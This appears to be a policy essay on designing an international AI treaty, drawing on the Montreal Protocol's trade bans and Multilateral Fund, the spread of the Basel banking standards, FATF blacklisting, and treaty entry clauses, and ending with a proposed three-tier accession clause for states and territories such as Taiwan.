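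The treaty text, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), set two conditions for entry into force on 1 January 1989. At least eleven states had to ratify, and together they had to account for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. The treaty therefore could not take effect until some large users had ratified it, however many small users joined.

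The number of ratifications passed eleven in October 1988, but the main European users had not yet ratified. The European Community and seven of its members, including West Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, ratified on 16 December. The Protocol took effect on schedule with 29 states and the Community as parties.

No single country used a third of the world's CFCs, so none could block the treaty alone. But the United States probably has well over a third of the world's advanced AI chips, so if an AI treaty had a similar condition based on computing power, the United States could stop it from taking effect by not ratifying.

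Consumption also counted in votes. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting could tighten the limits if they represented at least half of the parties' total consumption, and the new limits would bind every party, including those that voted against. Cancelling the planned 50 per cent cut was harder, because it required two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of consumption, and otherwise the cut would go ahead.

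In 1990 the parties dropped the weighting by consumption. Under the amended rule, a decision to tighten the limits needs a two-thirds majority overall, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. This gave developing countries a collective veto in the same year that the parties offered them money. At Copenhagen in 1992 the parties moved the end of CFC production in rich countries up to 1996. According to a United Nations handbook, those changes bound all parties from September 1993 without further ratification.

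Parties to the Protocol have not always had the same obligations, because adding new chemicals has usually required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009) lists 196 parties to the Protocol in October 2009, including every state, but only 160 to the 1999 Beijing Amendment, then the latest.

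### The ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 cut non-parties off from trade in stages:

- From 1990, parties could not import the controlled chemicals from non-parties.
- From 1993, developing-country parties could not export them to non-parties. The 1990 amendment extended this ban to all its parties.
- The parties were to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of them from non-parties. This ban began in 1993.
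- The parties were to consider a similar ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that it was not feasible.

The 1987 text also discouraged rich countries from selling to outsiders, through the way it measured consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a country with a consumption limit of 100 tonnes made 130 and exported 30, so that its consumption counted as 100. From 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If the 30 tonnes went to a non-party, its consumption would count as 130, and to stay within the limit it would have to supply its own industries with 30 tonnes less.

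Article 4(8) exempted a non-party from the import bans if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the controls and it had submitted data to show this. This exemption made the bans easier to defend under trade law, because they depended on how a state behaved and not just on whether it had joined. But a developing country could avoid the bans more easily by joining. To qualify for the exemption, a non-party had to comply with the trade ban itself and with Article 2, which contains the timetable for rich countries. The ten-year delay was available only to parties.

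Taiwan could not become a party but adopted the controls, partly to protect its exports. This is an encouraging precedent for an AI treaty, although drafters would do better to write an exemption that covers territories as well as states.

### Ten extra years

Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could delay each control measure by ten years, but its use could not exceed that limit during the delay. Americans used more than a kilogram each, while India's use was a small fraction of the limit.

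This gave poor countries a lot of room to grow. China and India together had about 2 billion people in 1990, so they could lawfully have used

2 billion × 0.3 kg = 600,000 tonnes a year

which was more than half of the roughly 1.1 million tonnes that the whole world used in 1986. The founders could begin without China and India, but could not protect the ozone layer for long if both built a refrigerator industry on CFCs.

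The delay was also risky because a developing country's later cuts would start from its average consumption in 1995–97, up to the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person. A government could raise its baseline by using more CFCs before then. The rule therefore rewarded states for doing more of what the treaty was meant to stop, much as a cut-off date for AI capability would. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic study, identifies the grace period as a cause of instability and works out when payments and sanctions could make cooperation stable. It also argues that developing countries didn't fully use their strong bargaining position on payments.

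A developing country could not easily take the extra time and then leave, because under the 1987 text it could give notice of withdrawal only after four years of being subject to the control measures. Article 17 required a state that joined late to meet immediately all the obligations then binding the original parties, unless it qualified for the delay under Article 5.

### The Multilateral Fund

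The 1987 text promised developing countries technical assistance and help in arranging aid, but it created no fund. Many governments considered this inadequate. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out the CFCs completely and to set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. If a factory had to replace its equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, for example, the Fund could pay for the conversion, but not for the rest of the factory. In the current text, published in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, Article 10 has changed from technical assistance to "Financial mechanism", and a new article on the transfer of technology follows it.

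The Fund's initial budget for 1991–93 was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined. Everyone understood the extra money to be mainly for China and India. Developing countries and donors have equal numbers of seats on the Fund's executive committee, and each group can block a decision. The amended Article 5 acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on whether the money and technology arrive. Their promise to comply was therefore conditional, and they could cite the condition if donors stopped paying.

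### When states joined

The table is based on the joining dates in UNEP's 2009 list. The totals include the European Community and leave out states that have since dissolved, such as East Germany.

| Year | Parties at year's end | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | Large European users ratify in December |
| 1989 | 52 | Protocol takes effect; consumption freeze begins for rich countries |
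| 1990 | 65 | Ban on imports of the chemicals from outsiders; London agreement on the Fund |
| 1991 | 73 | Fund begins work; China joins on 14 June |
| 1992 | 96 | India joins on 19 June; London Amendment takes effect on 10 August |
| 1993 | 130 | Limits on exports to outsiders; Fund becomes permanent; ban on imports of listed products |
| 2009 | 196 | Timor-Leste joins, the last state to do so |

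China and India each joined the Protocol on the same day as the London Amendment, after the parties had agreed on the Fund. Indonesia and Pakistan did the same in 1992. China wanted economic growth and expected a fairly smooth change to new chemicals once the payments were settled. India hesitated longer because it objected to rich countries setting the terms and would find it hard to regulate its many businesses that used CFCs. It eventually ratified both agreements to receive the payments and avoid the trade restrictions.

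When Timor-Leste joined on 16 September 2009, UNEP celebrated in *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009). In a decision published by UNEP, the other parties recognised that the country would have trouble meeting phase-out dates only months away, and they urged one another to help it. The Protocol took effect for Timor-Leste two weeks before developing countries had to stop using CFCs. Membership stays universal only if each new state also joins. InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, lists the later accessions of South Sudan in 2012 and Palestine in 2019, which brought the total to the 198 parties in IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard*.

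### Why everybody joined

Barrett gives most of the credit to the trade penalties. In a 1997 article, *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*, he showed that a credible threat to restrict trade with outsiders can sustain full participation, in which case members never have to carry out the threat. The dates give his explanation some support. Twelve states joined in the last three months of 1992, just before exports to outsiders became harder, compared with eight in all of 1991.

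But the same dates also fit an explanation based on payments. The London Amendment had taken effect that August, and in November the parties made the Fund permanent from 1 January 1993, the day the export rules changed. A government that joined in December 1992 might have wanted the money, the chemicals or both. The four Asian countries that joined the Protocol and the amendment together are good evidence that money mattered to some large states. It can't have been essential to every developing country, because more than twenty, including Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria, joined before the London meeting, though some of these may have expected money to follow.

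Others stress industry's interest in the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* notes that CFCs were no longer under patent and no longer earned DuPont large profits, and that the company had researched replacements it could sell. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* says that American companies held patents on newer chemicals and saw an advantage in spreading their use through the Protocol. But DuPont had cut back its research in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. The replacements cost more, and few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. Companies therefore supported a worldwide ban once they thought some regulation was coming anyway.

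*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, a later version of Dugoua's study, found that the Protocol itself increased scientific research and innovation on alternatives to CFCs, whose production and consumption fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade. This effect on innovation complicates the common claim that countries joined because cheap substitutes already existed. If the treaty made substitutes better and cheaper, it lowered the cost of joining for states that had waited, and their late accessions would be partly a result of other states having joined earlier.

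Economists have used ratification records to try to separate some of these influences. In *Why Cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) studied each nation's decision whether to ratify using a correlated probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no choice while allowing one nation's choice to depend on those of others. They rejected free riding as a motive for staying out and found little evidence that nations followed their largest trading partners. Most nations seemed to act without regard to what others did.

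That result counts against a simple version of the trade explanation, in which a country joins because its main customers have. It doesn't rule out Barrett's version. If governments expected nearly all their trading partners to join eventually, they would all have faced much the same threat, regardless of which partners ratified first.

A yes-or-no model also leaves out how long each government waited. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the ratification dates. In his model, governments decide in every period whether to take part, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. New members can speed up the treaty's growth by making joining more attractive to the rest, or slow it by making staying out more attractive. He estimated the direction and size of this effect for the Protocol and ran simulations to explore what could produce it.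 The method suits the question, but it depends on the model to separate the influence of other members from benefits that were growing anyway. As substitutes improved in the early 1990s, many governments would have had better reasons to join even if they had ignored one another.

Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the Protocol's amendments. This supports linking trade to environmental treaties, but the amendments came after most states had joined, so the finding is weak evidence about why they joined.

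The effects of the Fund and of Article 4's trade measures are hard to separate because all states faced the same treaty, the main changes came within about three years, and a threat that works rarely has to be carried out, which leaves few penalties to count. The trade measures probably made staying out unattractive, and the Fund probably made joining acceptable to the large countries that could have made their own CFCs. The records don't show whether either would have been enough alone.

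### Whether frontier AI has a substitute

Most people hardly noticed the end of CFCs, because refrigerators that run on other chemicals still keep food cold. Some uses of frontier AI may have similar substitutes. A hospital that wants to read X-rays or a company that wants to translate documents could use a smaller or more specialised model, which even the strict MIRI-linked drafts might allow. No country expected to dominate the others by using CFCs after the rest had stopped, but a government might want the most capable AI system to stay ahead of others. That government has no substitute, because any model it could train within the limit would be equally available to its rivals.

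Innovation might also weaken an AI treaty. Once CFCs were restricted, chemists looked for other ways to cool refrigerators, and each success made compliance cheaper. More efficient algorithms, by contrast, would weaken a compute threshold. A treaty could pay for research on safer designs, but no test can yet show that a very capable model is safe, whereas inspectors can test a refrigerant for chlorine.

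Payments would have to be much larger too. Even with the extra money, the Fund's budget for its first three years would cover the rental of chips for only one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A government that expects frontier AI to transform its economy would want far more than the cost of the run to give it up.

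## Banking rules: standards written by a club and adopted worldwide

Unlike the Montreal Protocol's rules, international banking rules spread widely without a treaty. In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from about a dozen rich countries, set out how much capital large international banks should hold. The rules had no legal force, yet more than 100 countries adopted them, most of which had no say in the text. An AI club's safety standards could spread the same way if companies had to meet them to win customers abroad, but a ban on frontier training would give some states a reason to allow such training.

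### From two regulators to more than 100 countries

In 1974 the collapse of two banks, Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National in the United States, exposed how poorly governments supervised banks' international business. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, responded by creating the Basel Committee, according to the *History* published by its host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). In March 2001 the committee's members still came from only 13 countries, ten of them in western Europe (BIS, *History of the Basel Committee and Its Membership*, 2001).

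A capital requirement is a rule that a bank must fund a minimum share of its assets with its owners' money, such as $8 of every $100 it lends to companies, so that the owners bear the first losses. The 1988 rules gave safer assets a lower weight:

required capital = 8% × total of (value of each asset × its risk weight)

Loans to companies counted at full value, most home mortgages at half and US government bonds at zero. A bank with $100 million of each therefore needed $12 million in capital, or 8 per cent of the $150 million that counted.

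The risk weights also favoured the countries that wrote them. A bank that made a two-year loan of $100 to a bank in France, which belonged to the OECD group of mostly rich countries, had to hold $1.60 of capital against it. For the same loan to a Brazilian bank, it had to hold $8. Brazilian banks faced this disadvantage when borrowing abroad whether or not Brazil adopted the rules.

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, traces the Basel Accord to a deal between the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. The Americans wanted stricter capital rules but worried that these would put their banks at a disadvantage. By some accounts, Japan, Germany and France then accepted the Anglo-American framework with minor changes because they feared their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. By 1994, all 129 countries in a BIS survey reported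 having capital requirements, and 92 per cent said they weighted assets by risk much as the Basel Committee did. Simmons acknowledges that these figures may be exaggerated.

### Why regulators copied the rules

Non-member countries adopted the rules partly to gain access to members' markets. A country that hosts a foreign bank is supposed to check that the bank's home regulator is adequate, which in practice means that the regulator follows the Basel standards. If it falls short, the host can make the bank set up a separate local company, which costs more to run than a branch. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) reports that a major reason Taiwan and South Korea adopted the first rules was to help their domestic banks enter these markets.

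Investors and rating agencies also came to expect compliance. A lender can't easily see how risky a foreign bank is, so it treats compliance as a sign of quality. In 1995 the governor of Australia's central bank warned that banks in countries that did not follow the rules could appear "somewhat inferior". China's state-owned banks championed the committee's second set of rules, Basel II, partly because it helped them attract foreign investors and improve their credit ratings.

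The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank added official pressure after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Indonesia, which was borrowing from the IMF, planned to raise its banks' minimum capital to 4 per cent by the end of 1998 and 8 per cent a year later. The estimated cost of reaching 8 per cent was about 15 per cent of a year's GDP. The two institutions also assessed countries' financial systems, but they had little power to enforce voluntary standards, as Walter notes in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response*. Simmons thinks market pressure mattered far more than IMF conditions.

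Regulators also had their own reasons for adopting the standards. Copying a respected standard saved them the work of writing one and protected them from blame if a bank later failed. In China, it also helped supervisors gain independence from politicians. Such motives may explain why, as Jones (2020) describes in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, regulators adopted rules meant for banks with trillions of dollars in assets even where the local banks were small and had yet to expand abroad.

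Jones and Zeitz found that, among countries with financial sectors of similar size, those with at least one domestic bank operating abroad had adopted about one more of Basel II's ten components by 2008 than those without one. The foreign-owned share of banking assets made no significant difference. These results support the market-access explanation, but the sample was small and Jones and Zeitz tested most influences one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

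### Adoption on paper

Jones and Zeitz also used surveys of 100 jurisdictions outside the committee to see how much of Basel II (2004) and Basel III (agreed in stages from 2010) each had adopted by 2015.

| | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the rules | 10 | 8 |
| Jurisdictions with at least one component | 71 | 41 |
| Jurisdictions with none | 29 | 59 |
| Average number of components adopted | 3.52 | 1.34 |

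Even these averages may be too high, because regulators reported their own progress and those with little to report were probably less likely to answer.

The Basel rules became much harder to apply over time. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600. Basel II relies on credit ratings, but in many poorer countries only the largest companies have them. Without ratings, its standard method gives nearly the same risk weights as Basel I, so a regulator does extra work for little benefit. A Basel III rule that encourages banks to hold stable funding may also discourage long-term lending, which matters more where companies have few other sources of finance.

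Some countries could adopt the capital rules easily because their banks already met them. More than a third of African regulators required more capital than either Basel II or Basel III. In a 2011 World Bank survey, only 15 per cent of regulators outside the committee thought that Basel II had significantly changed how much capital their banks held. Counting the countries that adopted the rules therefore exaggerates their effect, as does counting the parties to a treaty that requires them to do what they would do anyway.

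Changing the law didn't always change banks' behaviour either. In Malaysia and Thailand, powerful families that owned banks resisted disclosure rules because the rules would have revealed how much the banks lent to connected businesses. Jones and Zeitz don't use their data to draw conclusions about whether banks complied.

### The 2008 crisis and the larger committee

The financial crisis of 2008 began in the club's own member countries, with losses on American mortgages that spread to European banks. Basel II had let large banks use their own models to estimate risk, which in some member countries cut the capital they had to hold by close to 30 per cent. American commercial banks had not yet switched to Basel II, so it can't have been the main cause. But the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* acknowledges that banks entered the crisis with too much debt and too little cash in reserve,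 and the club's members supervised many of those banks.

In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, which includes the large emerging economies, called on the bodies that set financial standards to review their membership. The Basel Committee admitted Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea in March 2009. Argentina, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa and Turkey followed in June. The committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including the European Union. South Africa is still the only African member. Some supervisors from other countries can comment on new proposals at an early stage through a consultative group.

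Countries had been following the Basel rules for up to two decades without getting a seat on the committee that wrote them. The new members got in because they had large economies and because the crisis had weakened the old members' claim to know best. A government that copied an AI club's standards shouldn't expect a vote in return. Members promise to apply the Basel standards in full to their international banks, and since 2012 they have reviewed one another's rules, while outsiders can choose which parts to adopt.

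Hong Kong has its own seat on the Basel Committee alongside China because the committee's members are central banks and regulators. An AI club of regulators might include Taiwan in the same way, although Taiwan does not belong to the Basel Committee and Beijing would have to tolerate the arrangement.

### Money laundering and the list

Countries adopted rules against money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime) less willingly. Simmons attributes the difference to whether other countries gain from copying a rule and whether the leading financial centre is harmed if they don't.

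| Rule | Do other countries gain by copying it? | Harm to the leading centre if they don't | How the rule spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes | High | Market pressure, with technical help from the BIS |
| Money laundering | No | High | Political pressure through an international body |
| Company accounts | Yes | Low | Foreign companies adopted US rules to list in New York |
| Sharing information on securities fraud | No | Limited | Agreements between pairs of regulators |

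When the United States required banks to report large cash deposits, customers who wanted secrecy became more valuable to countries that still offered it. In 1988 Congress told the Treasury to negotiate similar reporting abroad and let the president cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American payment system. The effort achieved little, partly because officials feared retaliation.

The United States and other rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to apply the pressure together. It has only 65 people in Paris, according to Lawfare. About 40 members belong to it, and most other countries belong to one of nine associated regional bodies and have promised to follow its standards. Teams of officials assess each country's laws. A country with too many failing marks gets time to improve, and the FATF puts it on a public list if it makes too little progress.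 Members can be listed too, and Turkey changed its laws after the FATF threatened to expel it.

The current system of lists dates from 2010. The FATF has asked its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, but banks also use the lists to decide which customers need closer checks. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that listing made international banks move money away from the listed countries, which pushed those countries to pass new laws. In a talk recorded by the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that after five years nearly all listed countries had a strong law against financing terrorism, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. The listed countries had started with weaker laws. Their own banks often lobbied for the new laws, although banks seldom lobby for stricter regulation.

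Listing may not do the financial damage that governments fear. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reported results that cast doubt on Morse's explanation. Later tests with fuller data found no link between listing and cross-border bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks consult many other lists and buy detailed information on individual clients, so one more list may change few of their decisions. A government that expects to lose business may still change its laws, even if the expectation is wrong.

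A new law isn't proof that money laundering has fallen, and no good data exist on how much takes place. The wider system of checks also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Morse described Caribbean countries where four or five international banks once served local banks but only one still does, partly because of the cost of checking customers. For a time, no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru.

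### What could carry AI standards abroad

Market entry is the closest AI equivalent to opening a bank branch in London. The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose models in Europe. A South Korean developer that wanted European customers would have to meet the Act's rules, and might then ask its own government to impose similar ones on local competitors. Companies will accept demanding rules to enter a market. When Daimler-Benz listed its shares in New York in 1993, American accounting rules turned a profit of DM615 million into a loss of DM1.8 billion.

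Cloud companies could play the part that banks play for the FATF. A few American companies supply much of the world's rented computing power. Their government could require them to find out who is renting a large cluster and why, and to check more closely when the customer's country has no safety rules. Chip exporters could do the same with buyers. Both would need a clear signal of which countries meet the standard, such as the certification of whole jurisdictions that Trager and colleagues proposed.

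Private demand for these standards may be weaker than it was in banking. Lenders lose money when a bank fails, so they have their own reasons to prefer banks with plenty of capital. A company that buys an AI service might prefer the model with fewer restrictions, because most of the danger would fall on other people. Governments would then have to create the demand themselves, for example by making companies liable for using models that hadn't passed a safety test.

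A club should also expect countries without frontier developers to adopt only some of its standards, or to copy them and never use them. A shorter version would suit these countries better. It could require owners to report large chip clusters and forbid large training runs without a licence, but omit the hundreds of pages on testing models that nobody there builds.

A ban on frontier training would be closer to the money-laundering rules, because each country that obeyed would make evasion more profitable for the rest. Suppose customers would pay $100 billion a year for models above the limit, split equally among developers in ten countries, so that each country's developers earned $10 billion. If nine of the countries enforced a ban, developers in the tenth could earn up to $100 billion. The nine could reduce that amount, but not to zero, by keeping the banned models out of their own markets.

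Market pressure would be least effective on a government that wanted a frontier model for its army or intelligence services. Such a project needs no foreign customers or investors, and its managers would not care about a poor rating. The FATF can read a country's laws, but a state could pass a complete ban and still train a model in secret. Adopting four of Basel II's ten components may still make a banking system somewhat safer, but a ban that exempted one military laboratory could fail completely. The club would have to negotiate directly with any government capable of running such a laboratory, and would need inspectors to check that it complied.

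## Entry clauses and partial membership

A state can join a treaty only if the states already involved have agreed to let it in, whereas any regulator could copy the Basel rules without permission. Under Article 15 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (British foreign ministry (FCDO) copy, 1980), the main treaty on treaties, a state may accede if the treaty allows it, if the negotiators otherwise agreed that it could, or if all the parties later agree. When drafters leave accession out, as in the two MIRI-linked drafts, a newcomer therefore normally needs every party's consent. The third party to such a US–China agreement would need two consents, and the hundredth would need 99. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law.

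### Five ways in

Most treaties do have an entry clause, and the wording largely determines who can keep a newcomer out.

| Open to | Example and wording | Who can block entry | Time taken | What a newcomer can bargain for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states | Limited Test Ban Treaty: "open to all States for signature" | No other party | Days, once its own parliament agrees | Nothing |
| A class of states | Vienna Convention: members "of the United Nations or of any of the specialized agencies", among others | Whoever controls entry to the class | The same, for states in the class | Nothing |
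| States that all members invite | NATO: members "may, by unanimous agreement, invite any other European State" | Any member | 11 months for Finland, 22 for Sweden | Little |
| Applicants that agree terms | World Trade Organization (WTO): "on terms to be agreed" | In practice, any member | Often more than ten years | Its own tariffs and extra time to comply |
| Applicants that meet criteria | Kimberley Process on diamonds: "all Applicants willing and able to fulfil the requirements" | Whoever judges the criteria | As long as new laws and checks take | Help in meeting the criteria |

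A clause that opens a treaty to a named class of members spares the depositary from deciding which governments count as states, but it shifts the dispute to whoever controls admission to that class. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto admission to the UN, but not to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Palestine joined UNESCO in 2011 despite American opposition, and that membership made it eligible to join the Vienna Convention, which it did in 2014.

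Under NATO's clause, the existing members do most of the bargaining. Finland and Sweden applied on the same day in May 2022, but Türkiye and Hungary held Sweden up for almost a year after Finland joined. Sweden tightened its terrorism laws partly to satisfy Türkiye. North Macedonia had earlier changed its name to end a Greek veto. A member of an AI agreement with this clause could likewise demand concessions unrelated to AI.

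*WTO Accessions* explains that applicants negotiate their terms of entry with the current members. Under the rules, two-thirds of the members can approve the terms, but the WTO's *Accessions* page for applicants says all members must agree. China's entry took fifteen years. China got time to adapt, but had to accept a rule that made it easier for other members to restrict its exports for twelve years. In March 2026, 22 economies were still trying to join, some after decades. The WTO's director-general called the process "arduous", according to the Ethiopian News Agency's *WTO Commends Ethiopia's Progress Toward Membership* (2026).

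Applicants can settle entry terms much faster when there are fewer to negotiate. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, a small Geneva organisation that gives developing countries legal help in trade disputes, can approve an applicant's terms in under four weeks, according to its *Accessions*. The main term is a payment, which for developing countries ranges from 81,000 to 486,000 Swiss francs, depending on their share of world trade and level of development. An AI agreement could set contributions by a similar formula, perhaps based on computing power, and leave only the inspection schedule open to negotiation.

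The Kimberley Process certifies rough diamonds to keep diamonds that finance rebel groups off the market. Its participants trade rough diamonds only with one another, so a producer has a strong reason to adopt the required laws and certificates. But the participants decide by consensus, so a single participant could block a decision, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Published criteria would protect an applicant better if technical staff judged whether it had met them.

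### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments have already negotiated entry rules for one AI treaty. In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature a convention that requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, so it would do little to limit frontier training.

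Under Article 30, the Council's members, the European Union and the non-member states that helped draft the text may sign. Data Phoenix's *Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty* lists eleven such non-member states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China, India, Brazil and South Korea did not help draft the text, so they have to join through Article 31.

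That article is much harder to satisfy. Nobody can accede until the convention is in force. The Council's Committee of Ministers, where its member governments vote, may then invite a state, but only with the "unanimous consent" of the parties. Any one party could therefore block an invitation, so San Marino could keep India out if it ratified. The committee also has to approve the invitation by a special majority, so European governments that never ratified the convention would help to decide who else may join. Countries "from all over the world" will be eligible once the convention takes effect, according to a Council of Europe notice, but only for an invitation.

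By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reported that sixteen of those states had signed within the first year. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and no other signatory had done so by late October.

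The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member of the Council. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the fifteen other European signatories. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May, and the parties could then start considering invitations.

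Ratification may be slow because it takes parliamentary votes and legal reviews. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, also reports the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's argument that governments gain a good reputation just by signing. Signatories must avoid acts that would defeat the convention's purpose, but they don't yet have to carry it out in full. An AI treaty could encourage signatories to ratify by reserving something valuable, such as chip imports, for states that do.

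An invited state could bargain over very little. It would negotiate its budget contribution with the Committee of Ministers, and it could choose how to regulate private companies. Norway has promised to apply the convention's main chapters to them, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The only reservation the convention permits concerns federal states. A non-European party couldn't vote in the Committee of Ministers, which approves amendments. But an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, so a non-European party could still block one.

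### Observers, adherents and associates

A government that can't or doesn't want to join a treaty may still want some of its benefits. Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention, a state can accept part of a treaty only if the treaty permits this or the other contracting states agree. Drafters who want partial membership therefore need to provide for it.

Observers attend meetings and receive documents, but can't vote. WTO observers contribute to the cost of the services they use, and nearly all are supposed to start accession talks within five years. Turkmenistan became an observer in 2020 intending to do so, according to a presentation by CAREC, a Central Asian cooperation programme, and it applied for membership the next year. But the deadline covers only the start of the talks. Algeria applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1987 and still isn't a member.

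An adherent is a state that declares it will follow a group's rules without becoming a member. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control group with 35 members, encourages states to apply its export guidelines and list of controlled goods in this way. Adherents can receive briefings and invitations to technical meetings, but they have no vote when the members change the list. They may apply for membership, which requires the members' consensus. India declared that it would follow the guidelines years before it joined in 2016. Israel made a similar commitment in the early 1990s and is still not a member.

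CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has associate members, which pay at least a tenth of what they would owe as full members. Their companies can bid for a limited share of CERN's contracts, their citizens can apply for some jobs, and their officials can attend open meetings of its council without a vote. A state that wants full membership can take a separate route. Its payments rise towards the full amount, and the council is supposed to decide whether to admit it within about five years. Serbia started on that route in 2012 and became a full member in 2019.

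Partial status tends to become permanent when the members lose nothing by keeping a state in it. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime already benefit from an adherent's restraint, and admitting the adherent would give another state a veto. Some states are also content with partial status, since an associate member of CERN gets access to the laboratory at a large discount. A deadline helps only if something happens when it passes, such as a required vote on the application or automatic full membership.

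### Taiwan

A clause open to "all states" wouldn't normally help Taiwan, because a depositary that doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state would refuse its accession. Taiwan belongs to neither the UN nor any of its specialised agencies, so the Vienna Convention's clause would exclude it too. The 1963 test ban treaty avoided the problem because it had three depositaries and one of them recognised the government in Taiwan.

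The WTO bases membership on who controls trade. *Barriers to universal membership* contrasts the UN Charter, which admits only states, with the WTO agreement, which also admits a "separate customs territory" that has full autonomy over its external trade. In 2020 the WTO began considering an application from Curaçao, which is part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands.

Taiwan joined on these terms in January 2002, about three weeks after China. Governments had agreed in 1992 that China should enter first. Taiwan has the same rights as other members, including a say in who joins. The Uzbek state news agency, UzA, reported in *Uzbekistan reaches final stage of WTO accession negotiations* that the country's only unfinished bilateral talks were with Taiwan.

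Fisheries agreements use the label "fishing entity". The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission manages tuna stocks that Taiwan's large fleet fishes. Its convention lets a fishing entity agree in writing to be bound, and Taiwan takes part in decisions as Chinese Taipei, alongside China, which is also a member. Arbitrators can settle disputes that involve Taiwan. The Kimberley Process likewise deals with Taiwan as a "rough diamond-trading entity". The Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states, but Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements with other subjects of international law, so such arrangements can still be binding.

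An AI agreement could let Taiwan join as a "chip-producing territory", defined by its control over factories and exports. China accepted similar wording in agreements on trade and tuna, but semiconductors are far more sensitive, and China might insist that any inspections of Taiwan's factories take place under Chinese authority. Taiwan also needs a more secure right to take part than a yearly invitation. It attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped after relations with Beijing worsened.

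### A three-tier clause for an AI agreement

The following clause combines some of these devices. The training limit is the same in every tier, because one unrestrained developer could harm everyone.

> Any state may declare that it will enforce the training limit and report all large chip clusters on its territory, and it becomes an **adherent** 30 days later. Adherents receive incident warnings and may attend open meetings. An adherent becomes an **associate** when the secretariat certifies that its chips match sales records, its law binds everyone who uses them, and inspectors can visit every large cluster. Associates may import AI chips for monitored sites and speak at all meetings. They pay a quarter of a party's contribution in the first year, rising to the full amount in the fourth. After two years without a proven violation, an associate may ask to become a **party** with a vote.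 It becomes one after 90 days unless two-thirds of the parties object and give reasons. An objection lapses after a year. A territory that controls its own chip exports and data centres may use this article on the same terms, without affecting any claim about its legal status.

Suppose a state hosts 200,000 H100 chips but has no frontier developer. Foreign cloud companies own the chips and rent them to customers abroad. Together the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, so the state matters to the agreement.

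The state makes its declaration on 1 March 2028 and becomes an adherent on 31 March. It then reports 200,000 chips, but the sales records list 206,000. The missing 6,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days, so the secretariat refuses to certify the state until it accounts for them. Officials eventually find them in a warehouse, and the parliament passes the necessary law. The state becomes an associate on 1 January 2029 and can import more chips. It asks for a vote two years later and becomes a party on 1 April 2031.

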